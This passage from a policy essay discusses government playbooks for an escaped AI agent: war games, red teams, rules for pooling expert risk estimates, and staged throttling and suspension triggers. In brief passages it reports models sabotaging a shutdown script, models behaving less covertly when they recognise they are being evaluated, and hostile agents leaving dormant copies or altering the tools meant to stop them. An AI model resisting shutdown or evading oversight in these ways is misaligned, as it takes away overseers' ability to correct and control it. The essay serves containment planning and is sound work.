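The planning Curi describes is mostly political. It focuses on educating members of Congress, because the executives want to influence the laws that would follow a disaster. A company has good reason to prepare for public anger, and some of what it tells Congress may be useful. But a hospital that has lost its computer systems needs to know when service will return and whom to call, and rehearsing a briefing for senators won't help with either.

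Even a thorough company exercise leaves out most of the people a suspension would affect. It includes no minister who could order the company to switch off its product, and no hospital manager who could explain what would stop working if it did. The players also share the company's interest in avoiding a suspension.

A joint drill could test how a company and a government communicate in a crisis. In a drill based on the Medicare breach, an OpenAI engineer would have had an hour to tell the Australian government about a break-in while the facts were still unclear. The company might have discovered that it did not know whom to call, and the government might have found that nobody was watching the tip-off inbox at night.

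### Language models as players

War games with people are slow and expensive, so researchers have started using language models as players. In February 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London published a study in which OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played rival leaders in a nuclear crisis. In 95% of the 21 games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon. No model surrendered or gave in fully to the other side's demands, although some reduced the level of violence. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games without a deadline and much more aggressive in games with one.

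Payne's games had no human players to compare with. The political scientist Reid Pauly studied records of American war games from the Cold War and found that senior players were generally reluctant to use nuclear weapons. These games differed from Payne's in many ways, though, and people may be more careful when colleagues are watching. A model may also treat a simulation as fiction, in which dramatic moves are normal.

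In 2024, Max Lamparth, then at Stanford, and colleagues had more than 200 national-security experts play out a fictional crisis between the US and China in teams, and had language models play the same scenario. The models and the people broadly agreed on many choices but differed significantly on particular actions, and some models tended to choose more violent actions than others. The researchers found a "farcical harmony" in the discussions that the models simulated among team members. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference.

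A simulated committee that can't disagree is a poor test of a plan for handling disagreement. Running it 1,000 times would not help, because the results would only measure one model's habits more precisely. Both studies used outdated models, and newer ones may play differently.

Models can still help prepare a game. An organiser could ask several models to look for flaws in the scenario, find contradictory orders or suggest a rival's moves, and then let people decide which suggestions deserve attention. Models should not supply the human reactions or recommend how far to escalate. In a game about an escaped AI agent, the players should also come from a different developer than the agent.

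### What a war game can show

War games are good at finding faults in a plan because a fault only has to appear once for somebody to fix it. Suppose a plan leaves two ministers each believing that the other must sign the suspension order, and this fault shows up in 30% of games. Four independent games have a 76% chance (1 − 0.7⁴) of revealing it.

Games are much worse at showing how often something happens. A mistake that people make half the time has a 1 in 16 chance of not appearing in four independent games, so four games without a mistake are weak evidence that a plan is safe. The games usually share a scenario and a facilitator, so they aren't fully independent. They also can't show how likely the crisis is, because the designers decide that it will happen. RAND's Robot Insurgency, for example, included rogue AI agents in all four sessions by design.

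Playing out a crisis may make people's probability estimates worse. When Tetlock had experts work through detailed scenarios of possible futures, the probabilities they assigned added up to well over 100%. Organisers should therefore collect any estimates the playbook needs before the game starts.

Games can also expose hidden value choices. During Cygnus, officials asked Jeremy Hunt, the health secretary, to approve emptying every intensive care bed in the country, which they said would save more lives overall. He refused, and officials wrote new procedures for such decisions. His refusal shows that the plan's writers had wrongly assumed a minister would agree to it, though it doesn't show that the plan was wrong.

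### Testing a draft playbook

A government could test a draft in about three months, starting with the cheapest checks.

1. Each person who worked on the draft writes down, anonymously, the assumption they trust least and what would happen if it were false. This gives private doubts a chance to surface before a senior official has defended the plan.
2. An outside red team receives the draft, the evidence behind it and the options its writers rejected. It chooses its own targets and includes at least one person who sincerely thinks the plan is too timid and one who thinks it is too drastic.
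3. Somebody calls every contact in the plan at night and at a weekend, starting from the developer's end, and records how long it takes to reach a person who can act.
4. The people who would really decide play a two-hour game, with a hospital manager, a developer's engineer and a junior official among them. The minister speaks last. The game starts on the first day of the crisis and withholds the cause.
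5. A second group plays a scenario that the red team wrote, in which the plan's main action is unavailable, for example because anyone can download the model.
6. Each fault gets a named owner and a deadline. Hallett recommends publishing a report within three months of an exercise and an action plan within six, except where national security prevents it.
7. The organisers rerun the parts that failed, preferably with different players so that they test the plan and not people's memory of the last game.

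The first war game should come early enough to change the playbook. A government that has already announced its playbook will be tempted to treat every fault as a problem with training rather than with the playbook.

Some red teams exist mainly so that officials can say they had one. One warning sign is that the team isn't allowed to question the plan's main assumption. For example, it may question how quickly a suspension takes effect but not whether it would stop the copies. Another is that the people who wrote the plan choose the team's members and receive its report first. Ministers should get the full report directly, because a summary can reduce a strong objection to "some experts disagree", as happened with the aluminium tubes.

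The easiest way to test an exercise is to ask what it changed. If nobody can name a trigger, phone number or assumption that is different as a result, either the draft playbook had no faults or nobody acted on the findings. The actions from Exercise Alice suggest asking again a year later, when the people who promised to fix the faults may have changed jobs.

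## Writing disagreement into the plan

Red teams and war games can remove many faults from a draft playbook, but they won't make the experts agree. The writers still have to choose how to collect the experts' answers to each question, and tell the minister what to do when those answers conflict. The first task is easier, because the evidence usually favours one method for each kind of question.

| Playbook question | Method | Reason |
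|---|---|---|
| Has the agent reached another network? | Engineers read the logs, and an outsider checks them | Looking is faster than forecasting |
| Will a host confirm a copy within three days? | Scored forecasters and AI systems from unrelated developers | Both have good records on questions like this |
| Which warning signs might come first? | Delphi panel with an open first round | Specialists can name signs the planner missed |
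| How many hours would hosts need to remove the copies? | Structured expert judgment with test questions | Past removals make good test questions |
| Who is behind a break-in? | Private probabilities for every possible culprit, adding up to 100% | People otherwise settle on the first suspect |
| Is something happening that nobody has reported? | Hourly check of prices on two exchanges | It is free and commits the government to nothing |
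| What would a suspension break? | Drills and war games that include hospitals | A fault has to appear only once for somebody to fix it |
| What has the plan overlooked? | Outside red team that chooses its own targets | The plan's writers share its assumptions |
| How likely is serious harm if nobody acts? | Estimates from both camps, kept apart | No track record shows which camp is better |
| How much disruption is a smaller risk worth? | Ministers, after hearing a citizens' assembly | No observation can settle a value choice |

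Most of these methods produce a single answer that a minister can use. Asking both camps about serious harm produces two, and whether a service is ordered to suspend may depend on what the planner does with them.

### Turning two estimates into one

In the invented case of the escaped agent, a suspension costs $2 billion and could prevent a $40 billion loss, so the minister should suspend the service if the chance of serious harm is above 5%. Suppose half the experts put that chance at 0.1% and half at 25%. These were the starting estimates of the sceptics and the worried specialists in the 2023 adversarial collaboration, though for a different risk, an existential catastrophe by 2100.

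A pooling rule is a fixed formula for combining several probabilities into one. If the rule is a plain average, 0.1% and 25% combine to about 12.6%, and the minister should suspend. Another common rule takes the geometric mean of the odds. The odds are 1 to 999 for 0.1% and 1 to 3 for 25%. Multiplying 999 by 3 and taking the square root gives odds of about 1 to 55, or 1.8%, so under this rule the minister should wait.

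The averaging rule also determines how much the choice of panel matters. The plain average passes 5% once a fifth of the experts are in the worried camp, while the geometric mean passes it only when about two-thirds are.

| Rule | Result | Defensible when |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 12.6% | One camp's model is roughly right and nobody knows which |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 1.8% | The experts have the same evidence and interpret it differently |
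| Multiplying the odds, with a correction for the shared starting estimate | 0.1% to 25%, for starting estimates between those figures | Each expert has separate evidence |
| No pooling | 0.1% and 25% | Defensible rules lead to different actions |

Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, recommend geometric pooling for experts who share their information and multiplicative pooling for experts whose information is private. They defend the plain average as a fair procedure but not as a way of getting closer to the truth. The online essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes a case where the plain average is also the best estimate. One expert has taken everything into account, the others add nothing, and nobody can tell which expert is the good one. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, reach the same result with simulations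 of a question that has two equally likely readings.

Both descriptions fit the AI camps. They have read much the same research and could summarise each other's arguments well, which favours the geometric mean. But they also have rival models of how the world changes, and one may be roughly right, which favours the average. More mathematics won't settle which description fits better.

Multiplication makes sense when experts have examined different things. Suppose one engineer has read the developer's logs and another has inspected the outside servers. Both started from the same estimate, but one now says 0.1% and the other says 25%. If they started from 0.1%, the engineer who still says 0.1% has learned nothing, so the combined estimate is 25%. If they started from 1%, one found reassuring evidence and the other found worrying evidence, and the combined estimate is 3.2%. An organiser who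 doesn't know the starting estimate can't use this rule.

When the estimates come from counts, the planner should combine the counts. If one engineer saw 25 escapes in 100 tests and another saw one in 1,000 similar tests, the best simple estimate is 26 in 1,100, or 2.4%. Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Geometric Pooling*, show that pooling probabilities instead can lose information about how much evidence there is. Suppose one person sees 70 heads in 100 coin tosses, another sees 30 in a different 100, and each works out how likely every possible bias of the coin is. Pooling those two sets of probabilities geometrically gives the same result as seeing 50 heads in 100 tosses, although together they saw 100 in 200. The result is still centered on 50% heads, but it is less certain than it should be.

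### Mistakes and manipulation

A stray estimate can distort either rule. If nine experts say 0.1% and a tenth mistakenly says 10%, the average rises to 1.1%, while the geometric mean stays under 0.2%. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* explains that random errors push an average towards 50%, because probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. The geometric mean is more sensitive to very low estimates. If the sceptics say one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the average hardly changes, but the geometric mean falls from 1.8% to 0.06%. The survey that asked the public for extinction risks in two formats suggests that few people can intuitively tell one in a thousand from one in a million.

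Commenters on the essay replied that averaging log odds, which gives the geometric mean of the odds, has done better than averaging probabilities on Metaculus questions. That is a good reason to use it for ordinary forecasts, but it is little evidence that the method works on a question where the camps differ by a factor of 250 and nobody can check the answer.

People can also manipulate the rules. Suppose the developer finds a reassuring log file that is three times as likely to exist if the agent is harmless. If the experts see it before the organiser averages their estimates, those estimates fall to 0.03% and 10%, which average 5.02%, so the minister suspends. If the organiser averages first and then adjusts the 12.6% for the file, the result is 4.6%, and the minister waits. A developer could therefore avoid a suspension by holding the file back until the panel has reported. Dietrich and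 List point out that geometric pooling prevents this because it gives the same answer whether the information arrives before or after pooling.

The plain average prevents a different trick, in which an organiser changes the answer to one question by adding others. Suppose three analysts consider whether a foreign government, criminals or a company test caused a break-in, and each gives 50% to a different culprit and 25% to each of the others. The geometric mean of the odds gives a probability of 32.5% for each culprit, which adds up to only 97.4%. The organiser can rescale the figures to 33.3%, but then the estimate for the foreign government depends on whether anybody asked about the other two.

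Elkin and Pettigrew's *Opinion Pooling* gives another argument for averaging. If everyone in a group values outcomes in the same way and expects one action to do better than another, averaging their probabilities will never reverse that ranking. Weighted averaging is the only method that produces a single set of probabilities and guarantees this for every decision. The experts can meet the shared-values condition by using the costs and losses that ministers have published.

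Averaging goes wrong when planners average each step of a forecast and then multiply the results. Suppose a worried expert thinks there is a 50% chance that the copies survive and a 50% chance that they then do serious harm, for a combined chance of 25%. A sceptic says 2% and 5%, or 0.1% combined. Averaging the steps first gives 26% and 27.5%, which multiply to about 7%. Each expert should multiply their own figures first, and planners should then average the results, which gives 12.6% here.

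Tammet and colleagues prove that the choice between the average and the geometric mean of two estimates never affects the decision when the threshold is 50%. Playbook thresholds will usually be much lower, so the planner should fix the rule for combining estimates before anyone sees them, then also calculate the result under the other defensible rules. If all the results fall on the same side of the threshold, the choice of rule doesn't affect the decision. If they don't, the minister should see both camps' figures, because a single number would hide that a statistician's choice of rule had determined the decision.

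### Belief and Plausibility

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, Lohn (2026) suggests asking experts for more than a probability. Lohn gives the example of a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. From those three sides, you might estimate the chance of rolling a star at 1/3. Lohn defines two further numbers. Belief is 1/6, because you know of one star on the six sides. Plausibility is 4/6, because the three sides you haven't seen could also have stars. The gap between Belief and Plausibility reflects how much you don't know.

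An expert on AI risk can give three numbers that add up to one: the strength of the evidence for a catastrophe, the strength of the evidence against it, and the expert's ignorance. In the die example, the numbers are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6, in that order. Lohn calculates a probability by dividing the evidence for an outcome by the total evidence for and against it.

The sceptics' 0.1% could come from the triplet [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5], and the worried group's 25% from [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. Both groups would have the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.05%, and would disagree only about how strong the case against it is and how much is unknown. Lohn doesn't claim that the groups hold these views, since nobody asked them. But if they did, arguing further about the case for catastrophe would be a waste of time.

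To act on the triplets, a minister has to convert each one into a single probability. Tammet and colleagues describe a common convention of adding half of the ignorance to the Belief. This gives 25% for the sceptics and 50% for the worried group, so both would suspend the service. With Lohn's formula, the sceptics are back at 0.1%. The choice of conversion makes as much difference as the choice of pooling rule did.

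Combining experts' judgments is just as sensitive to assumptions. Lohn takes two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, their combined Belief is 32% and their Plausibility is 100%. If the remainders represent certainty that no catastrophe will happen, a formula called Dempster's rule puts both Belief and Plausibility at 4.2%, while Yager's rule, which treats conflict between experts as ignorance, puts Belief at 3% and Plausibility at 32%.

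The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh showed that Dempster's rule can give odd results. In a version of his example, one analyst is 99% sure that a foreign government broke into a system and gives 1% to a company test. Another is 99% sure that criminals did it and also gives 1% to a company test. The rule discards every combination in which the analysts contradict each other, so it assigns 100% to a company test.

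Lohn accepts that the rules can give "strange and varied outcomes", and says the aim is less to measure risk than to communicate it better. For a playbook, the most useful part of the brief is two questions that need no formula: how strong is the evidence that this will happen, and how strong is the evidence that it won't? Planners can print the answers beside each probability.

### Is one probability enough?

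Many decision theorists would say the extra numbers are unnecessary. In the standard theory, which Elkin and Pettigrew set out from the statistician Leonard Savage's work, a decision-maker needs only a probability for each state of the world and a value for each outcome. A minister who refuses to choose a probability still has to suspend or wait. Waiting makes sense only if the chance of harm is below 5%, so a minister who waits has in effect put the chance below 5% without having to defend that judgment.

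Refusing to choose between the experts' estimates can also waste money. Suppose officials accept a deal only if both camps expect it to make money. A contract pays $100 if the agent does serious harm, and someone offers to sell officials one for $5 and buy an identical one from them for $10. Sceptics think the contract is worth 10 cents, so they reject the purchase. Worried experts think it is worth $25, so they reject the sale. Officials therefore turn down both deals, though accepting both would have guaranteed a $5 profit. Anyone using a single probability would accept at least one of them, because the contract can't be worth both less than $5 and more than $10.

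Officials could accept both offers if they came together, since both camps would see the profit. In an emergency, though, decisions tend to come one at a time. Requiring everyone to agree before a suspension also gives the sceptics a veto, because the service stays on unless someone acts, so the rule amounts to using the lowest estimate.

These are good arguments against giving the minister a range and no instruction, but weaker arguments for hiding the range. A 25% estimate based on thousands of tests and a 25% guess justify the same action tonight, but only the guess is likely to change much after another day of investigation. Defenders of single probabilities would agree, and would add that a good forecaster knows how far new evidence could move the estimate. A minister who receives only "25%" doesn't know that, so the answers to Lohn's two questions belong beside it.

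### Choosing by regret

Another approach is to look for an action that would not be a terrible mistake whichever camp is right. Suppose the government has a third option, throttling, in which the developer stops its AI agents from opening outside connections but keeps basic services running for hospitals. Suppose also that throttling costs $400 million and prevents 95% of the harm.

An action's regret is how much more it costs than the best action would have, given what turns out to be true. Costs in the table are averages in billions of dollars.

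| Action | Cost if the chance is 0.1% | Cost if the chance is 25% | Regret at 0.1% | Regret at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.96 | 1.10 |
| Throttle | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Wait | 0.04 | 10.00 | 0 | 9.10 |

The minimax regret rule is to choose the action whose largest regret is smallest. Here that action is throttling, whose largest regret is $360 million, compared with $1.96 billion for suspending and $9.1 billion for waiting. The sceptics would still consider throttling a waste of money, but a much smaller waste than suspending.

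Throttling also makes the argument about pooling unnecessary, because it has the lowest expected loss whenever the chance of harm is between about 1.1% and 80%. Both the geometric mean (1.8%) and the average (12.6%) fall in that range. When experts are deadlocked, a planner should therefore look for another action before trying a different way to combine their estimates.

Minimax regret ignores how likely each camp is to be right, so it would give the same answer if 99 of 100 experts were sceptics. The people with the most extreme estimates set the range, which gives them a reason to exaggerate. If planners apply the rule to the bare outcomes, "harm" and "no harm", instead of to the experts' estimates, it will favour suspension over waiting even if the chance of harm is one in a million. Planners should decide in advance whose estimates mark the ends of the range. The median of each camp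 is a reasonable choice.

The answer also depends on whether throttling works. Robust decision making, a method RAND researchers developed for long-term problems such as water supply, tests for this kind of dependence. Analysts try each option under many combinations of assumptions, often thousands, and look for the conditions under which it does badly. They then change the plan or arrange to watch for those conditions.

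| Harm that throttling prevents | Throttling is cheapest if the chance of harm is | Best action at 1.8% | Best action at 12.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.1% to 80% | Throttle | Throttle |
| 75% | 1.3% to 16% | Throttle | Throttle |
| 50% | 2% to 8% | Wait | Suspend |

If throttling prevents only half of the harm, the choice of action again depends on the pooling rule. A drill that measures how well throttling works is therefore worth more to the planner than another expert panel on the chance of harm. The drill should not rely on the agent's cooperation. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe controlled experiments in which o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs. Clearer instructions reduced sabotage but did not eliminate it in some models.

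### Staged triggers

A plan can start with cheap actions that officials can easily undo, then move to expensive ones as evidence arrives. For the escaped agent, the stages might be as follows.

1. A developer or hosting company finds an unexplained copy. The developer isolates it, saves the logs and phones the duty officer within an hour. Nobody has to estimate anything.
2. An outside organisation confirms the copy, or the developer can't account for every copy within 12 hours. The duty officer orders throttling, which ends after 72 hours unless a minister renews it.
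3. Deleted copies reappear, or a copy reaches a live hospital, bank or power system. Both camps update their estimates. If both are above 5%, the minister suspends the service. If only one is, throttling continues until the minister makes a written decision.

Moving to the last stage should depend on evidence that would change the sceptics' minds. Their odds that the agent is dangerous are 1 to 999 and the threshold is 1 to 19 (5%), so the evidence must be about 53 times as likely if the agent is dangerous as if it is harmless. If both camps agree that deleted copies would reappear in 60% of dangerous cases and 1% of harmless ones, the ratio is 60, and seeing copies reappear would raise the sceptics' estimate to 5.7%. If the sceptics think ordinary backup software would restore the copies in 5% of harmless cases, the ratio is only 12 and their estimate rises to 1.2%. The planner can settle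 how often copies return in harmless cases by deleting harmless files on similar servers and counting how many come back.

The government needs a separate observation before it declares an all-clear. If the copies stay deleted, the worried experts' estimate falls only from 25% to 12%. To bring it from 25% to below 5%, the government would need evidence more than six times as likely if the agent is harmless as if it isn't, such as a full inspection of the outside servers that finds nothing.

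Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, explains why ending a response too early is dangerous. If officials lift containment before they have removed the threat, they face it again, and a hostile system might have left dormant copies on other devices. For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit-breakers that reset quickly, like trading halts on a stock exchange. If a system is working to undermine human control, the recommended response is deliberate, authorised escalation. In the first hours nobody may know which kind of incident it is, but isolating the system is a sensible first step because it is in the mildest class of response for both.

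But small steps could give a hostile system time to prepare for larger ones. The plan should therefore let the minister skip a stage when an observation suggests active resistance, such as an agent altering the tools meant to stop it.

The camps may also agree on preparations. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders will be readier to order a shutdown if the country can cope with one. If better hospital backups cut the cost of a suspension from $2 billion to $1 billion, sceptics would welcome the lower cost of false alarms, and the threshold for suspending would fall from 5% to 2.5%, as worried experts would want.

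### Dissent, expiry dates and scores

A plan with staged triggers should still record who disagreed. Summaries can weaken a dissent, as happened with the dissent over Iraq's aluminium tubes. The dissenters should therefore write their own entry of about 100 words, and officials should copy it unchanged into every summary. The entry should give their probability estimate, their main reason, their relevant expertise, what they would do instead, and what observation would change their minds.

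Dietrich and List distinguish a compromise, which members adopt only when acting for the group, from a consensus, which they all come to believe. A playbook needs only a compromise, so an expert can sign it and still dissent.

Each estimate should also have an expiry date, for example six months after the panel gave it, or sooner if a developer releases a much more capable model or reports a serious incident. When an estimate expires, it is safer to keep its trigger in force, mark it as out of date in every briefing, and require a review within 30 days. If the trigger expired too, a country with a slow civil service could be left with no plan.

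Scoring old estimates gives the review evidence about whose forecasts have been accurate. The organiser can use the Brier score for short-run forecasts, such as how quickly hosts remove copies. Staged triggers also produce evidence about the bigger dispute, because the early stages may occur often. The chance that 20 escaped agents in a row would all be harmless is about 0.3% if 25% of such agents are dangerous, and about 98% if 0.1% are. Twenty harmless cases would therefore be strong evidence against the worried camp's estimate for this kind of incident, though not against its estimate for a much more capable agent.

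However, throttling can make it hard to tell whether an agent was dangerous. If the agent did no harm after officials cut its connections, it may have been harmless, or the throttling may have worked. Investigators need to study a copy of the agent afterwards, and the two camps should agree beforehand what result would count as dangerous. Otherwise each will interpret the incident as support for its own view.

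### What staged plans cost

Staging takes time. On the worried camp's figures, throttling costs $900 million on average and a suspension costs $2 billion, a difference of $1.1 billion. Since only a quarter of cases are dangerous, immediate suspension would be better only if waiting for confirmation added more than $4.4 billion of damage in each dangerous case, or 11% of the $40 billion. A government can shorten the delay by authorising the duty officer to throttle a service without calling a minister.

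Detailed triggers are also easier to game. A developer could delay confirming a copy, or report five linked incidents as unrelated. Triggers based on laboratory tests can also miss covert behaviour. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which found that models often recognised when researchers were evaluating them and then behaved less covertly. An outside hosting company's records are harder to fake, so at least one trigger at each stage should rely on evidence that the developer doesn't control. Publishing the triggers helps companies comply, but it also helps them evade the triggers. Random inspections can reduce that problem while keeping the triggers public.

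The most serious drawback may be unclear responsibility. After a disaster, the minister could blame the plan, the planners could blame the experts, and the experts could point out that both estimates were in the file. Elkin and Pettigrew argue that a group is responsible for the pooling rule it chooses, since a bad rule can cause a loss that acting on any one member's estimate would have avoided. A playbook should name one official who signs for the rule and one minister who signs for the threshold. Anyone who overrides a trigger should also sign for that decision and give a reason.

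### Plans built on one camp's view

A government could avoid most of these drawbacks by picking a side. It would suspend the service as soon as anyone confirmed a copy if it were worried, or leave it running until somebody got hurt if it were sceptical. Either instruction fits on a card, officials could practise it in an afternoon, and everyone would know who had chosen it. Following it would also be faster than waiting hours for two panels of experts to update their estimates.

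The price of picking the wrong side is high. Suppose a country has ten such incidents a year.

| Plan | Average yearly cost if the sceptics are right | Average yearly cost if the worried camp is right |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend every time | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| Throttle every time | $4 billion | $9 billion |
| Wait every time | $0.4 billion | $100 billion |

These totals depend on throttling being as effective as the example assumes. They also leave out politics. A plan that only one camp believes in may not outlast a change of minister, and sceptical officials may look for reasons not to carry out a worried government's plan.

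One-sided instructions make the most sense in the first hour, when there is no time to consult anyone and the available steps have small downsides. They also make sense if throttling fails in drills and the only real choices are to suspend or wait. The government then has to act on somebody's estimate and should say whose it is.

A one-sided plan also needs a way to change course, which Britain's influenza-only strategy lacked. A government that adopts one camp's plan for AI can add the other camp's trigger to the same card and name the official who has to watch for it.
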